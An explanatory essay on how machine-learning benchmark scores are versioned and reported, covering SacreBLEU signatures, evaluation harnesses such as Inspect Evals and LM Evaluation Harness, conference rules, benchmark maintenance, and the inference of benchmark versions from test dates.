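In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018), Matt Post found differences of up to 1.8 points between common configurations. Post also released SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the standard test sets, calculates the score and prints a signature next to it. In the original format, a signature looks like this:

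BLEU+case.mixed+lang.en-de+numrefs.1+smooth.exp+test.wmt17+tok.13a+version.1.2.12

This SacreBLEU signature records that the program kept capital letters, scored English-to-German translations against one reference translation, and used a particular smoothing method. The test set came from the 2017 edition of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. The last two parts give the method for splitting words and the version of SacreBLEU.

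Authors only have to paste in the signature that SacreBLEU generates. However, SacreBLEU can name the test set only when it supplies that set, so anyone who scores against their own reference file gets a signature that doesn't identify the test set.

SacreBLEU became a standard tool, but Marie and colleagues found that copying scores from other papers for comparison was still common in 2019 and 2020, after the signature was available. A signature lets a reader check whether a copied score is comparable, but authors can leave it out or ignore it.

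Many researchers then moved to COMET, a trained model that scores translations, and the problem came back. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) reported that COMET scores were not comparable between papers, partly because papers used different software versions and did not clearly identify the scoring model. The paper introduced SacreCOMET, a new tool that generates a signature for COMET.

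### Task versions and default settings in current harnesses

The Language Model Evaluation Harness, an open-source program from the research group EleutherAI, reports a version number next to each result. Each task, meaning the harness's implementation of a benchmark, has its own number, which the developers raise whenever they change the task in a way that affects scoring. Biderman and colleagues call this "not a panacea" and still advise researchers to rerun the models they compare against. But they write that if earlier work used the harness, a reader can be confident of getting the same results by rerunning the version it used.

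That holds only if the dataset has not changed. LM Evaluation Harness' *Task Configuration Reference* lists a setting for the dataset's name but no separate one for its commit. Users can specify the commit in a field for extra loading arguments, which is empty by default.

LM Evaluation Harness' *Your First Task* includes a sample task for GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, that gives the dataset's name, the test split and "version: 1.0", but no commit. If someone corrected ten answers in the dataset, a fresh download would contain the new answers, but the harness would still report version 1.0. The harness reads this number from the task's metadata, as LM Evaluation Harness' *Task Class* shows, so it changes only when a person changes it. Individual tasks may well include a commit, but a user has to open the settings to find out.

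Lighteval, Hugging Face's harness, has a setting for the dataset revision, but the *Lighteval documentation* lists its default as "None" and the default task version as 0. MTEB is safer because each of its dataset definitions refers to a specific revision, so users get a pinned dataset by default.

| Harness | Dataset pinned by default? | Version reported with the result |
|---|---|---|
| MTEB | Yes | Package, dataset and model |
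| Inspect Evals | Recommended to task authors, but not enforced | Task |
| LM Evaluation Harness | No, but the user can add a commit | Task, if its author set a number |
| Lighteval | No, but the user can set a revision | Task number exists, 0 by default |

Inspect Evals has the most useful task version numbers for comparing scores. Under its *Task Versioning*, every task has a number and a letter, such as 3-A. Contributors must raise the number if a change could make results non-comparable, such as a new prompt, a corrected dataset or a bug fix that affects scores. The letter changes when the commands for running the task change, so readers who only want to compare results can ignore it.

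Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* gives results for two versions of MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions. GPT-4o won a medal in 31.8% of competitions on version 4-B and 18.2% on 3-A. The guide attributes the lower scores on 3-A to a shorter time limit. That is plausible, but the 13.6-point gap could also be due to chance. The standard errors are 9.9 and 8.2 points, which give the gap a margin of error of about 25 points if the runs are treated as independent.

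The changelog for 4-B lists a longer time limit, adjustable computing resources and a different way of downloading the data. None of these changes MLE-bench's own questions, so a record needs both the task version and the benchmark's version.

### Rules that mention versions

The clearest conference rule on reporting versions is in the paper checklist of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. The 2025 checklist tells authors who use existing datasets or code to "state which version of the asset is used". This binds them only loosely, because they must submit the checklist but may answer "no" to a question if they justify it. The instruction is also part of the guidance for a question about licences, where authors could easily miss it.

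NeurIPS has a stricter rule for new datasets. Since 2025, it has required authors who submit one to its datasets and benchmarks track to describe it in Croissant, a machine-readable format from the industry group MLCommons. Croissant has fields for the dataset's version and for the hash of each file, but the version is only recommended. These fields help later users pin the dataset to a specific version, but the rule doesn't require those users to state the version when they report a score.

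Developers who publish a model on Hugging Face can also add its evaluation results in a machine-readable format, including the commit of the dataset. Doing so is optional.

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper with non-binding proposals for retiring or updating faulty benchmarks, says that the version "should be immediately visible alongside the benchmark name in all references" and that each version should have a DOI. It also suggests that conferences and regulators discourage the use of retired versions, and that the EU's AI Office publish a list of them and require developers to update their model documentation.

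Official guidance in the United States is voluntary too. In 2026 NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, but NIST does not regulate AI companies and could not enforce the guide.

Enforcement can also weaken. Inspect Evals once required contributors to follow its best practices, which include pinning. It has since stopped accepting code for new evaluations, and its *Technical Contribution Guide* describes those standards as "no longer enforced here", though still useful for checking one's own work. Contributors who fix existing tasks must still follow the rules on version numbers, so a reader can see when a contributor changed a task. However, an unpinned dataset could change without a new version number.

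For now, reviewers, editors and leaderboard operators have the most influence. A reviewer can ask for the version of each benchmark in the main results table, which authors can supply in a few minutes if they pinned the run. Leaderboard operators can refuse entries that omit the version. Both are easier to enforce than a demand for the full record.

### How well developers maintain versions and reach users

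The best count of maintenance practices is in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which scored 56 medical benchmarks 0, 1 or 2 on each of 46 criteria. One criterion is whether there is "a clear plan for updates and version control". A benchmark earns one point for a stated intention to update and two for a clear plan for updating and managing versions.

In their worked example, a set of 61,097 questions from medical licensing exams gets one point. Its files are on GitHub, so the edit history exists, but its developers gave no plan for updates. This is common among benchmarks. A careful user could pin a version but would not know when to expect a change or where to look for a notice.

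Of the 56 benchmarks in the sample, 55 were publicly available, but 45 had no clear maintenance plan and 35 had no public channel for feedback. The reviewers used only public material and gave the lower score when it was vague, so these figures reflect what developers documented. Some developers may maintain their benchmarks without a written plan. The audit covers benchmark developers, and there is no comparable count of how many papers report the version they ran.

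Even a developer who writes a good notice may not know whom to send it to. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, which measure harmful behaviour such as bias or bad mental-health advice. The developers often did not know who was using their work, or whether anyone was. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference but still couldn't tell whether other groups had adopted it.

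That developer had planned to maintain the benchmark but lost the incentive after receiving no feedback. Only one of the five updated a benchmark regularly. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and did not plan to.

Interviews with five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' own network and social media, can't show how common this is. They also focused on whether benchmarks keep up with a changing world, and developers might respond differently to a report of a wrong answer. But the account fits the way people get benchmarks. Someone who downloads a public file usually leaves no contact address, and someone who gets the benchmark through a harness may never visit the developer's page.

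(Neglect does have one advantage for comparability. A benchmark that nobody updates keeps its faults, but it doesn't change between two papers.)

San Joaquin and colleagues recommend publishing notices in the same places as the original benchmark and writing directly to important users. Direct messages would reach the few users a developer knows. To reach the rest, including people who have never heard of the maintainer's changelog, the notice has to appear where they run the test. A harness could compare the pinned commit with the newest one and print a warning if they differ, leaving the user to decide whether to update.

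### Guessing the version from the date

For papers that give no version, San Joaquin and colleagues propose that if a model's developer reports testing it before the date of a revision, readers should assume the test used the previous version. They present the rule partly as an incentive for developers to test again and say so if they don't want readers to treat their scores as out of date.

The rule works well when a benchmark has had one announced revision, because only the maintainers and people with early access could have run the new version before its release. But the paper has to give the date of the test, and many give just the date of publication.

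The rule can give the wrong version when a laboratory runs an older copy. Suppose Arithmetic-200 has three versions: 1.0 from January, 2.0 from 1 June and 3.0 from 1 September. A laboratory downloads version 1.0 in April, keeps it on its own server and tests a model on it in July. Its paper gives the July date but no version. The test took place before version 3.0 came out, so under the rule a reader assumes the previous version, 2.0. The laboratory used 1.0, which has the wrong key for item 17.

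People end up with older copies of a benchmark for ordinary reasons. The files may be left over from an earlier project, or the harness package may lag behind the repository, as VLA-Arena's did. Pinning also makes this more likely, because a pinned run keeps using the old version until someone changes the pin. Inspect Evals gives instructions for installing MLE-bench 3-A even though 4-B has replaced it, and a researcher needs the older version to reproduce an earlier result.

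It is just as unsafe to assume that every test after a revision used the new version. This assumption isn't in the proposal, but a reader who sorts scores by date could easily make it. If the revision was undisclosed, there is also no announced date for separating the scores.

A test date still narrows down the possible versions. A laboratory that tested a model in July used version 2.0 or an older one, unless it had early access to 3.0. If the two remaining versions differ by k items out of n, the reader can compare the scores with a margin of k/n. To find out which version was used, the reader needs the laboratory's record of the version number, a hash, or its saved responses to an item that changed.
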